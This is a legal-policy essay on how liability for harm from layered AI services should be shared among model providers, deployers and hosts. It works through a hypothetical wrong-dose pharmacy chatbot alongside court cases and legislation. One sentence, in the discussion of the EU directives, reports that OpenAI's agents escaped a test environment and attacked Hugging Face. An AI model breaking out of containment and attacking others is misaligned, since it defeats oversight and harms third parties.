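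Otherwise the loss stays with the company that assembled the product. In a case that reached the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, families sued Fuji over deaths involving a generator. The trial court found that Fuji had made only the engine and so had no duty to warn the victims about the generator.

According to *The Buck Stops Here*, an article in the Florida Bar Journal, the seller of a sound part is not liable for failing to warn about the finished product or for defects in that product. The reason is largely economic. A maker of valves or plastic may sell to thousands of businesses, and learning how each one uses the material and writing warnings for every use could cost more than the sales bring in. The assembler already knows the use.

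Whether the model in the pharmacy's chatbot was defective depends on where the error began. If the model turns "once a week" into "once a day" even when the source text is clear, the patient has a decent argument that the model was defective. The provider would answer that general-purpose models are widely known to make mistakes, and that a steelmaker isn't liable when a customer makes surgical implants from ordinary steel. If the database used the abbreviation "qw" and the model handles "weekly" well, the patient's argument is much weaker, because the fault lies in the combination of database and model, which the pharmacy put together.

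The provider might still be liable for its part in the integration. The Restatement's commentary counts a supplier as a substantial participant if, for example, it helps redesign the product around its component. Technical advice about the component isn't enough by itself. A provider probably wouldn't be liable on this ground just because the pharmacy followed its published guide, but it probably would be if its engineers spent a month at the pharmacy writing the chatbot's instructions and connecting the database.

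The component rule has the awkward side effect of giving providers a reason to stay out of their customers' businesses, even where their engineers would have spotted the "qw" problem in a day. Strict liability for providers might instead draw them in, as Kahn predicted.

AI models differ from engines and steel in two ways that weaken the comparison. First, providers increasingly sell models for particular uses. Plaintiff Magazine's *Products liability*, written for lawyers who represent injured people, describes how California judges have distinguished "building block" products, whose sellers the component defence protects, from products designed for a specific use. A provider that advertises a medical edition of its model would struggle to call it a building block. Second, a provider that hosts its own model keeps changing it after the sale. Fuji could not replace the engine inside a customer's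 generator overnight, but an update in June can break a chatbot that worked in March. The rule therefore suits a model that the pharmacy downloaded and froze better than one that the provider keeps changing.

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the Journal of Tort Law, extends the reasoning behind the rule to AI. It divides the making of an AI system into programming, fine-tuning and implementation. Different companies often handle different stages, and others supply inputs such as labelled data. The article proposes several factors for courts to weigh, which the table applies to the methotrexate case.

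| Factor in the article | How it might apply to the wrong dose |
|---|---|
| Relative expertise | The provider knows the model, and the pharmacy knows medicines |
| Where in the life cycle a precaution is most efficient | Probably at the pharmacy, if a database check would have stopped the error |
| Context of deployment | Advice to patients about a dangerous drug, which the pharmacy chose |
| Whether the supplier should have foreseen the use and its risks | Medical questions in general, yes; the "qw" shorthand, perhaps not |
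| Each company's participation in the harmful outcome | Depends on whether the provider helped to build the chatbot |

Most of these five factors favor holding the pharmacy liable, though that could change if the model provider knew of a flaw and did not disclose it. Weighing the factors is fairer than applying a flat rule, but the outcome is much harder to predict, so the pharmacy and the provider could both go to trial expecting to win.

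The doctrine also applies only where a court accepts that the chatbot is a product. American courts have not settled that question, although the judge in the Character.AI case let a claim against Google as a component maker go ahead.

### Businesses that blamed the chatbot

Courts have had less trouble with the simpler question of whether a business can disown what its chatbot told a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him that passengers could buy a ticket at the regular price and claim the discount afterwards. According to Schneier, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions." On 14 February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims, held the airline liable for the misinformation, as the German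 law firm Kanzlei Dr. Bahr reports in *Zivilgericht British-Columbia*. The damages were about 650 Canadian dollars.

The Air Canada chatbot decision is weak evidence about liability in layered services, although the airline's odd defence made it famous. It doesn't bind other courts, no supplier took part, and the airline told the tribunal almost nothing about how the chatbot worked.

A German case from May 2026 comes much closer to the pharmacy's situation. The website chatbot of Aesthetify, a company offering beauty treatments, falsely told visitors that its two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and a consumer association sued. The company replied, much as a pharmacy would about "qw", that an outside firm had built and trained the chatbot using only the company's own texts, none of which contained the false claim. It added that nobody could tell whether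 the wording of the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had produced the answer.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm disagreed and treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, according to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*. The judges noted that the company had easily stopped the false answers after the complaint by adding an instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The company's control over the application was therefore enough to make it responsible, whatever happened inside the model. It was also responsible for the contractor that built the chatbot.

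DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reads the Canadian and German decisions together as early signs that judges will hold chatbot statements to the same standards as fixed text on a website. That reading is sensible, within limits. The Hamm case concerned misleading advertising, the association won only an order to stop and 260 euros in costs, and no model provider was a party. The ruling was also not final in June 2026, because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

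The better-known German ruling concerns Google. When people searched for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for a scam, Google's AI summary answered yes and connected the publisher with subscription traps. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that never mentioned the publisher. On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), banned Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to 250,000 euros for each breach.

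German law had required search engines to act only once somebody reported an obvious violation. The Munich judges refused to extend this rule to Google's AI Overviews. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, they reasoned that the summaries put things in their own words, that they contained claims found in none of the linked pages, and that the publisher could not have sued the linked websites for statements those sites never made. The judges also rejected Google's argument that users could check the links for themselves, because the chance to disprove a statement does not normally relieve whoever made it of liability.

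Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, concludes that companies must now answer for whatever their generative systems tell the public, and finds several other German rulings heading the same way. For layered services, that conclusion goes further than the Munich judgment supports. Google both supplies the model and runs the service, so the court never had to choose between layers. The judges held Google responsible because it had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and because only Google could influence the algorithms. When two companies are involved, these reasons can apply to different ones. In the methotrexate case, the pharmacy introduced the AI and offered it to users, while the model provider controls the algorithms.

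The ruling may not survive appeal either. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal. On 1 June a Berlin court took the opposite view of AI summaries in a trademark dispute over cheap imitations of branded perfumes, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reports that the judges saw the summaries as only a new way of showing search results, over which Google had no decisive influence. The facts partly explain the split, since the Berlin summaries repeated what other websites had published, while the Munich ones contained fabrications.

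### A vendor sued in place of its customers

Derek Mobley, the claimant in *Mobley v. Workday*, is a Black man over forty with a disability. He applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software, which employers use to screen applicants, and every application failed, often within minutes. As Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*, Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue any of the employers that had deployed the software.

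US job discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court in northern California, dismissed claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally but allowed claims of disparate impact, meaning a practice that hits one group harder whatever the motive. She reasoned that Workday's customers had plausibly handed it the job of rejecting applicants, and that its software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" rather than applying the employers' criteria by rote. In May 2025 she allowed the age claims to go forward as a nationwide collective action. HR Dive reported that she refused to dismiss them in 2026. Nobody has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

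Mobley is often listed with the chatbot cases, but it offers mixed support for a deployer-first rule. Its agency theory adds the vendor as a defendant without releasing the employer, which remains responsible for its hiring even when a vendor helps. Deployer-first supporters will prefer Chang's answer to the objection that employers can't see how the software decides. Chang argues that employers have enough control because they keep the right to cancel the contract, reconfigure features, audit the results and override individual rejections. A pharmacy has the same powers over its chatbot.

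Chang distinguishes vendors that take a substantive part in a decision from those that only provide a tool, such as a database with no scoring. Workday is more like a company that sells finished pharmacy chatbots than like the provider of the underlying model, which may not know whether its customer is using the model to screen applicants. The case also depends on the word "agent" in employment statutes, so it would give the methotrexate patient little direct help.

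### Protecting developers in federal law

In Washington, the deployer-first view appears mostly as a way to protect developers. On 20 March 2026 the White House published *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations to Congress. The framework is not binding and warns against open-ended liability, according to a law firm alert by Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework* quotes its recommendation that states should not be able to penalise AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

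The recommendation covers less than its supporters and critics tend to assume. It would clearly protect a provider whose model a fraudster used. It may not cover the pharmacy chatbot's bad advice, because nobody set out to break the law and an order to compensate a patient may not be a penalty. The law firm Alston & Bird found it unclear how far the recommendation is meant to displace state law. Treasury Secretary Bessent later said that creators are liable for what they build. That is compatible with the recommendation if developers answer only for their own failings, but when a model helps a fraudster because its safeguards are poor, both the developer and the fraudster are at fault.

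Supporters say that making developers pay for every possible use would make AI too costly to build in the United States and drive the work abroad, according to The Fulcrum's *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?* The day the White House published its AI framework, Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, said it would put corporate interests above the public's (*White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People*, 2026).

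Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had already proposed a more detailed liability shield in June 2025, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors when a "learned professional", a licensed person who exercises independent judgement, uses the product to serve a client. In her office's announcement, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis argued that doctors, lawyers and engineers still have a duty to verify what the system produces and to stand behind their advice. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*. Like the AI LEAD Act, it lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

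To qualify for the immunity, the developer must publish two documents before release: a model card, which describes the training data, testing and limitations, and the model's governing instructions. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety. It must also tell professionals about known failure modes. It has 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new flaw, and it loses the immunity if missing that deadline causes a later injury. The immunity covers ordinary carelessness but not recklessness or wilful misconduct, so a provider that never tested dosing schedules could be immune as long as it met the disclosure requirements.

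The RISE Act would not protect the provider in the methotrexate case, because no professional relayed the chatbot's answer to the patient. If a pharmacist had asked the same model and repeated its answer, the provider could be immune, and the patient would have to seek compensation from the pharmacist and the pharmacy. The bill's best feature is probably that it gives providers a reason to steer customers towards arrangements in which a qualified person checks the answer.

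Its definition of a developer is less careful because it includes anyone who markets an AI product under their own name, regardless of who made the underlying technology. A pharmacy chain that put its logo on the pharmacist's tool might therefore claim the immunity too, leaving the patient with a claim against an individual pharmacist.

### What small deployers cannot do

According to the bill's own findings, many AI systems disclose so little that professional users have difficulty judging when to rely on them. This is the main weakness of the deployer-first view. The problem is worse for a corner pharmacy than for a hospital, and testing will not solve it. If the model gets one dosage answer in 1,000 wrong, a pharmacy that tries 200 questions has about an 82 percent chance of seeing no errors. To have a 95 percent chance of catching one, it would need to try roughly 3,000 questions, have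 someone qualified check the answers, and start again whenever the provider updated the model.

A deployer won't learn much about a model's flaws from its own experience. Suppose 5,000 small pharmacies use the same model, each giving 2,000 dosage answers a year, and a flaw injures one patient in every 100,000 answers. About 100 patients are hurt each year, but each pharmacy sees an injury only once in 50 years on average. The pharmacy or its insurer pays and treats the case as bad luck. Only somebody who can see all the claims together would recognise a flaw in the model.

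Mobley shows the same difficulty from the victim's side. Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications during the period the suit covers. If Mobley had sued the employers, each could have pointed to a single unremarkable rejection, and the alleged pattern would have been split across more than a hundred lawsuits.

One reply is that a deployer can guard against a flaw without finding it. Aesthetify stopped its chatbot's false answers without repairing the model, and a dose lookup blocks a wrong schedule whether the error came from the training data or from an abbreviation. This reply is persuasive wherever a cheap, independent check exists. It fails for a chatbot that gives open-ended advice, such as whether a new symptom can wait until Monday, because no table lists the answer. A small deployer could decline to offer that service, and perhaps should, but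 it would then lose the business to larger rivals.

The App Association, a trade group for small software companies that mostly build on other companies' technology, has a different answer. It wants responsibility to depend on what each company knows and how much it can reduce the risk, without rules that stop small firms from competing. At a conference in Boston in September 2025, it moderated a panel on how developers, deployers and users should share liability on that basis. Its members would gain if model providers bore more of the loss, but the principle is sound and close to the factors in the Journal of Tort Law article.

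In the methotrexate case, it would make the pharmacy pay for leaving out a check it could easily have made, and the provider pay for any flaw it knew about and didn't disclose. If both happened, the patient has a hospital bill and each company has a good reason to blame the other. A large provider can afford to argue over the shares for years, but the patient and a small pharmacy probably cannot.

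## The case for letting the victim collect from any layer

The patient in the methotrexate case dealt only with the pharmacy, and cannot see the provider's test results, the pharmacy's logs or the contract between the two companies. To prove how much each company contributed to the wrong dose, the patient would have to work out something that the companies themselves may not be able to. Aesthetify, the beauty company in the Hamm case, told the court much the same about its own chatbot.

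Some lawmakers and campaigners would therefore let the patient collect the whole loss from any liable company, and leave the companies to divide it afterwards at their own expense. They argue that the patient should not bear the risk that one of the companies can't pay. The companies chose one another, signed the contracts and could have asked for proof of insurance first, whereas the patient could do none of this. The argument applies whether the provider or the pharmacy was better placed to catch the error.

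The patient must still prove that a company is liable before collecting from it. Joint and several liability only spares the patient from arguing over each company's share of the blame and from bearing the loss when a liable company cannot pay.

### The $1,000,000 loss under each rule

Suppose a patient loses $1 million, and a court assigns 50 percent of the blame to the model provider, 40 percent to the pharmacy and 10 percent to the hosting platform. The pharmacy has only $200,000. Under several liability, the patient collects $500,000 from the provider, $100,000 from the platform and $200,000 from the pharmacy, leaving $200,000 unpaid. Under joint and several liability, the patient collects the full $1 million, and the provider and the platform cover the pharmacy's $200,000 shortfall.

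How the companies split the loss depends on the rules for contribution. Some courts divide an uncollectible share among the remaining companies in proportion to their fault, which here means five to one. In other courts, the company that paid the patient bears the whole shortfall.

| Rule | Patient receives | Provider bears | Pharmacy bears | Platform bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $800,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
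| Joint and several, shortfall spread by fault | $1,000,000 | $666,667 | $200,000 | $133,333 |
| Joint and several, no spreading, patient collects from the provider | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several, no spreading, patient collects from the platform | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |

The mixed rule that most American states use gives an odd result on these facts. If full liability starts at 50 percent of the fault, the provider owes the patient everything and the patient receives $1,000,000. If it starts at 51 percent, no company reaches the threshold and the patient receives $800,000. One percentage point changes the patient's recovery by $200,000, and a jury would have very little basis for choosing it.

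Several liability is even harsher on the patient when a company is missing from the case. Many American states let a jury assign fault to a company that the patient has not sued or cannot bring to court. If the provider is an overseas laboratory, the pharmacy and the platform will both blame it, because any fault the jury shifts to it reduces what they owe. With the shares above, the patient would collect $200,000 from the pharmacy and $100,000 from the platform, and would bear the other $700,000 despite not being at fault.

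### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has already chosen joint liability for defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A chatbot that the pharmacy launched in November stays under the old rules, probably until somebody substantially modifies it.

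Article 4 defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their own name on it. This applies even if a business gives its software away. The pharmacy is therefore very likely the manufacturer of its chatbot, although it trained no model and customers use the chatbot for free.

Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, thinks that merely using somebody else's AI does not make someone a manufacturer, and gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT. She is not a manufacturer on this view, but she still answers for mistakes in her letters under the older rules. By the same reasoning, a pharmacy would fall outside the directive if its pharmacist asked a chatbot about methotrexate and repeated the answer over the counter. The same wrong dose could therefore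 fall under strict liability or ordinary negligence, depending on who typed the question.

The model provider is treated as the maker of a component. A component can be intangible and need only be "inter-connected" with the finished product, which seems broad enough to include a model that the pharmacy accesses over the internet. If a defect in the model makes the chatbot defective, the provider is liable, and so is the pharmacy, because a manufacturer is responsible for defective parts that it chose to build in.

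The provider has a defence if the problem came from the design of the finished product or from the pharmacy's instructions to the provider. In the version of the case where the database contained "qw", the provider would argue that the pharmacy's choice of database and its failure to check doses made the chatbot defective. If the court agreed, only the pharmacy would owe the patient anything, so joint liability would not help the patient. The American rule on components leads to a similar outcome. Manufacturers can ordinarily argue that a defect arose only after the product reached the market, but not when it came from a software update within their control. A provider whose June update broke the chatbot therefore could not rely on the state of the model in March.

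Articles 9 and 10 help patients who cannot find out what happened within the chain of companies. For chatbots, these articles may matter more than joint liability. A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut either presumption. These rules move much of the burden of explaining a model's behaviour from the patient to the companies.

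When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 lets the patient claim all of it from any of them. A company can't reduce what it owes the patient because a third party also contributed to the damage or because its terms of service limit its liability, but it can if the patient was partly at fault. The European Union lets each member state decide how the companies recover the cost from one another, so the 50/40/10 division might be different in Portugal and Austria.

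If the manufacturer of the product or component is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from its importer or authorised representative. According to EUbusiness, the aim is to ensure that a victim can always claim from an operator inside the EU. This works well for physical products such as kettles, but when a German pharmacy rents an American model over the internet, the likeliest importer may be the pharmacy, which the patient could have sued anyway.

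A special rule lets a company agree by contract not to seek recourse from a small software maker. Suppose the pharmacy chain buys a prescription-reading module from a firm with 12 employees on these terms. If the module is defective and the chain compensates the patient, the chain bears the whole loss, though the patient can still sue the small firm directly. To qualify, the firm must have been a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market. Its partner and linked companies count towards its size, so a start-up controlled by a technology giant would normally not qualify. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a survey of national drafts, reports that Germany and Slovakia left this rule out, and that the German government thought existing contract law made it unnecessary. That is believable,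 because the rule only applies where the two companies have agreed to it.

The directive's largest gap is the narrow range of losses it covers. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. The directive excludes property used only for work and the defective product itself. The methotrexate patient's hospital bills and lost earnings qualify because they result from an injury. The directive would not cover Jake Moffatt's overpriced air ticket, the harm to the Munich publisher's reputation or Derek Mobley's rejected job applications. The new rules would have helped claimants in almost none of the disputes that have tested AI companies in court so far.

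Free and open-source software is also exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside any commercial activity. A pharmacy that builds on a model published by volunteers would have one fewer party to share the loss with. Januschewsky doubts that a free tool on a business's own website would qualify, because the commercial setting probably matters more than the price. It is unclear whether that reasoning covers a large company's free open-weight model, and a great deal of money depends on the answer.

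### Late national laws and a withdrawn directive

A directive binds governments, which must turn it into national law, and a patient generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company. By August 2026 only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished this step, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another 12 member states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and the firm found no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

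Some countries have caught up since then. The German parliament passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) calls it the first comprehensive overhaul of German product liability since 1989. In Austria, according to Januschewsky, consultation on a ministry draft ended on 12 November, and by 4 December, five days before the deadline, the government had not sent a bill to parliament. In a country that is late, the patient would have to rely on the older national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

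The national laws will also differ where the directive allows it. Most drafts keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's does not. A provider that could show that no known test would have revealed its model's trouble with "weekly" might avoid liability in Germany but not in Finland. If it does, the pharmacy may too, since every manufacturer can use the defence, and the patient would then need to prove negligence. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose an easier test for when proof is difficult enough to trigger a presumption, and that the directive may not permit this.

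In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. In some cases courts would have had to presume that a company's carelessness had caused the AI's output, and they could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The proposal could have helped people whose losses the product directive excludes, such as job applicants unlawfully rejected by a hiring system. It would have left the division of liability among defendants to national law, so it would not have required joint liability.

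The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave the European Parliament a different but compatible reason on 22 October 2026: national governments were reluctant, and no agreement was in sight.

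That day's debate split the centrist parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI with an exploding phone charger, for which everybody would expect the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, and that its developers were falling behind American and Chinese rivals. The split did not follow party lines exactly. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the German conservative Axel Voss wanted liability requirements as part of an international inspection regime.

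Kokalari's argument is weak on compensation. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, has pointed out that its fines can punish a company without paying the victim anything. But the charger is a poor example for the other side, because the Product Liability Directive will apply to an AI product that injures someone much as it applies to a charger. The case for a new law is stronger for financial loss, for discrimination, and for harm during testing, which van Sparrentak also wants to cover. A company is not liable under the directive if it never put the product on the market or into service. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the directive would have given no remedy, and Hugging Face could not have claimed under it in any case because it is a company.

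The Commission has shown little sign of changing its mind. In mid-October Henna Virkkunen, who runs its technology policy, was still insisting that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

### Two American drafts

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a July 2026 model bill for state legislatures, would make every developer, distributor and deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm jointly and severally liable, so each could owe the victim the full amount. It covers general-purpose models that could cause death or serious harm if they ran without meaningful human control, but not models built for one narrow task. A company that hosts a model or sells access to it counts as a distributor, so all three companies in the methotrexate case could be defendants.

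The institute gives much the same reasons as it does for putting the provider first, but adds that developers use contracts to push liability onto customers who can barely test the model. The bill would also void promises to indemnify the developer, but the patient could seek payment first from the pharmacy or the platform.

When the companies divide the loss afterwards, the court must consider four things:

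- how far each company's contribution to the model's capabilities, configuration or deployment was a proximate cause of the harm
- how far its decisions contributed to the defect
- what access it had to information about the model's behaviour and risks
- how close its actions were to the harm, in time and in function

In the wrong-dose case, closeness weighs against the pharmacy, which delivered the answer. Information weighs against both the provider, which had the test results, and the pharmacy, which had the complaints. The other two factors depend on where the error began, which the companies will dispute. The bill doesn't assign weights to the factors, so a judge could defend a 50/40/10 division or one that put most of the blame on the pharmacy. The bill also doesn't specify who covers the share of a company that cannot pay. On the figures above, that determines whether the platform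 pays $133,333 or $300,000.

The joint liability rule also applies only if the model itself is defective. If the model is sound and the pharmacy's database caused the error, the patient must rely on ordinary state law. A smaller flaw is that the rule makes each company liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause, which a defence lawyer could read as liability for its own portion only, much like the confusing passage in the AI LEAD Act. Here, though, joint liability is fairly clearly the better reading, because the bill gives every defendant a right of contribution, which a company liable only for its own portion would not need.

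Colorado came closer to enacting such a rule. In a special session in August 2025, Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced *Concerning Measures Effective No Later Than June 30, 2026, to Increase Transparency*, a bill to replace the state's 2024 AI act. It would have made the developer and the deployer of an algorithmic decision system jointly and severally liable for any violation of law that the deployer's use of the system facilitated. That would have departed sharply from Colorado's usual rule, under which each defendant pays only its own share.

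A developer could escape joint liability by proving that the deployer had misused the system and that the developer had taken all reasonable steps, "contractual or otherwise", to prevent this. It also had to show that it could not have foreseen the misuse or had specifically ruled it out in its disclosures to the deployer. So a model provider that knowingly sold access to pharmacies could not have relied on a line in its terms forbidding medical advice. The bill defined developers to include companies that sell or distribute a system to deployers, which might have covered some platforms. The bill might not have helped the methotrexate patient, because a court that would treat discrimination in hiring as a "violation of law" might not treat a careless answer as one.

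The liability clause was a main point of conflict between the sponsors and the technology industry. Lawmakers could not agree, so they cut the bill down to a delay, moving the start of the 2024 act from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The 2026 law that replaced the act instead divides liability by relative fault. One state's retreat is weak evidence about the merits, but it suggests that model providers will strongly resist paying damages that their insolvent customers cannot.

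### Britain's pay-first rule for self-driving cars

Britain found a way to pay victims quickly without making them choose a defendant. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the car's motor insurer pays the people who were hurt, including the person in the driving seat. An injured cyclist does not have to prove that the software was defective or that the carmaker was careless, or identify the supplier that wrote the faulty code. The insurer can then claim from anyone who would have been liable to the cyclist under ordinary law, such as the carmaker or a software company.

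If the owner alters the software in breach of the policy, or fails to install an update they know or should know is critical to safety, the insurer may refuse to pay for the owner's own injuries. It must still pay the cyclist, but can recover the money from the owner. Parliament wrote these rules before such cars were on sale, so there is hardly any record of how well insurers recover money from manufacturers.

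Suppose the same rule applied to the pharmacy's chatbot, and the pharmacy had to carry $1,000,000 of insurance. Its insurer would pay the patient in full, then recover $500,000 from the provider and $100,000 from the platform. The insurer would bear the remaining $400,000, which matches the pharmacy's share of the fault, so the provider and the platform would not have to cover that share if the pharmacy couldn't pay.

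The comparison has two weak points. Every car on a British road must be insured, and its insurer can be traced from the number plate, while no general law in the United States or the EU makes a business insure its chatbot. The insurer's recovery also depends on ordinary liability law. If the law treats the model as a service and nobody can prove that the provider was careless, the pharmacy's insurer bears the whole $1,000,000 loss. A pay-first rule would then work as a deployer-first rule with compulsory insurance.

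### What the platform and the insurers would object to

The platform has the strongest objection to joint liability. If the provider is the unreachable overseas laboratory and the pharmacy has $200,000, the platform pays $800,000 for a loss that was 10 percent its fault. The platform might have earned a few thousand dollars a year from the pharmacy. Patients' lawyers would also have good reason to look for some small fault in whichever company is richest, and a rich company facing a claim for the full loss may settle a weak case rather than risk having to pay it all.

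The usual reply is that someone has to bear the shortfall, and if the company with 10 percent of the fault doesn't, the patient with none will. That is persuasive in this patient's case, but it would be less so if the patient had ignored a label that read "once a week" and shared 10 percent of the blame. It would then be fairer to spread the shortfall over everyone at fault, including the patient.

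Supporters also argue that the platform can protect itself in ways the patient cannot. It can require customers who give medical advice to carry insurance, charge them more, or turn away model providers with no assets. But a cloud company with a very large number of customers cannot examine them all, and the easy response is to demand expensive insurance from every small business, so a start-up with a harmless travel chatbot would pay for the risks of the pharmacy. Germany's Bundesrat (2026), which represents the states, pointed to the costs of the new product liability law for manufacturers, especially component makers, and for newly covered businesses. A fault threshold would protect the platform, but at the patient's expense whenever the main wrongdoer cannot pay. Compulsory insurance for risky uses, as in the British rule, deals with the problem more directly.

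The other drawback is contribution suits. After the patient's case ends, the companies may return to court to argue over their shares of fault for the same chatbot, with new experts and the same gaps in the logs. Supporters can answer that several liability moves this argument into the patient's own case, where the patient needs experts to defend a high share for each solvent company and waits for the money until the argument is over. Companies that do business together can also agree in advance on a formula for dividing the damages, or send the dispute to an arbitrator.

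This answer works for a $1,000,000 loss but much less well for small ones. Suppose a wrong dose leads to a $20,000 hospital bill and a contribution suit would cost $50,000. No sensible company would bring that suit, so the loss stays with whichever company the patient picked. Most patients will pick the pharmacy, because it is the one they know. Joint liability could therefore become a deployer-first rule for ordinary injuries, which would make it hard to connect the injuries that one flaw causes at many pharmacies. An insurer that covered many of those pharmacies could bring their small claims against the provider together, if the pharmacies had not already signed away their rights of recourse.

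## Whether the hosting platform should pay

Joint liability is hardest on the hosting platform, which may be the richest company in the chain and the least at fault. How unfair this is depends on what the platform does, because "hosting platform" covers four different kinds of business.

A compute cloud rents out processors, and its customers decide what to run on them. A model-access cloud, such as Amazon Bedrock, runs other companies' models and charges businesses to use them. A repository, such as Hugging Face, publishes model files that anyone can download and run elsewhere. An app store puts the app on the patient's phone.

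| Host | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cloud | Who the customer is and how much computing they use, but normally not the conversations | The customer's whole account, but not one bad answer |
| Model-access cloud | Questions and answers as they pass through, though it may not keep them or let staff read them | Some kinds of text, a version of a model, or a customer |
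| Repository | The files, the documentation and the number of downloads | New downloads, but not the copies people already have |
| App store | The app's description, age rating, reviews and payments, but not the conversations | New downloads and updates, but not a web version of the same product |

Only the model-access cloud processes the text of the methotrexate answer, and even it would struggle to catch the mistake. It could block every answer that pairs methotrexate with "daily", but some cancer treatments use daily doses, so the filter would also block correct answers at a cancer clinic. The app store never sees the answer, but it might receive forty reviews complaining of wrong doses, which is more warning than a compute cloud would get.

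One company can run several of these businesses. Google rents out processors, sells access to models and operates an app store, so a patient with a claim against Google needs to identify which of these activities contributed to the harm.

### The case for a shield

Hosts like to compare themselves to telephone companies, which aren't liable when a caller gives bad medical advice. The comparison suits a compute cloud well, because hospitals and banks pay it to leave their data alone, and making it liable for whatever its customers run would give it a reason to inspect that data. The comparison suits a model-access cloud less well, because the service it sells generates the advice.

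Repositories can argue that they host too many models to check. Hugging Face lists more than two million, most of them free. If a proper safety check cost $500 per model, checking them all would cost over $1 billion, and a repository facing that bill would probably delete most of its models, including harmless ones. Hosts also fear being sued too often. A cloud company with hundreds of thousands of business customers could become a defendant whenever somebody sues one of them, and it would have to pay for its defense even when it won.

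Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 may already protect American hosts. It forbids courts to treat the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This is why a person defamed on a social network can usually sue whoever wrote the post but not the network. Some opponents of the AI LEAD Act point to Section 230 as protection that companies already have, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

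A host's legal protection depends partly on who created the harmful text. A company loses the protection if it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. An app store can fairly say that the pharmacy and its suppliers produced the wrong dose. A model provider would struggle to say the same about its own model's answer. The model-access cloud falls in between, because its machines produced the text, but with another company's model and the pharmacy's instructions.

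Section 230 also blocks only claims that treat the host as a publisher, so a claim about a product's design may get around it. When social media companies used Section 230 to seek dismissal of a large group of suits by families who blamed their products for harming children, a federal judge in California dismissed only some of the product claims (*ECF 430 Order granting and denying in part*, 2024). Lena Kempe, a lawyer who advises technology companies, expects the same reasoning to weaken Section 230 for AI. She writes in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) that if a chatbot is a product, its maker may struggle to claim a protection meant for interactive computer services.

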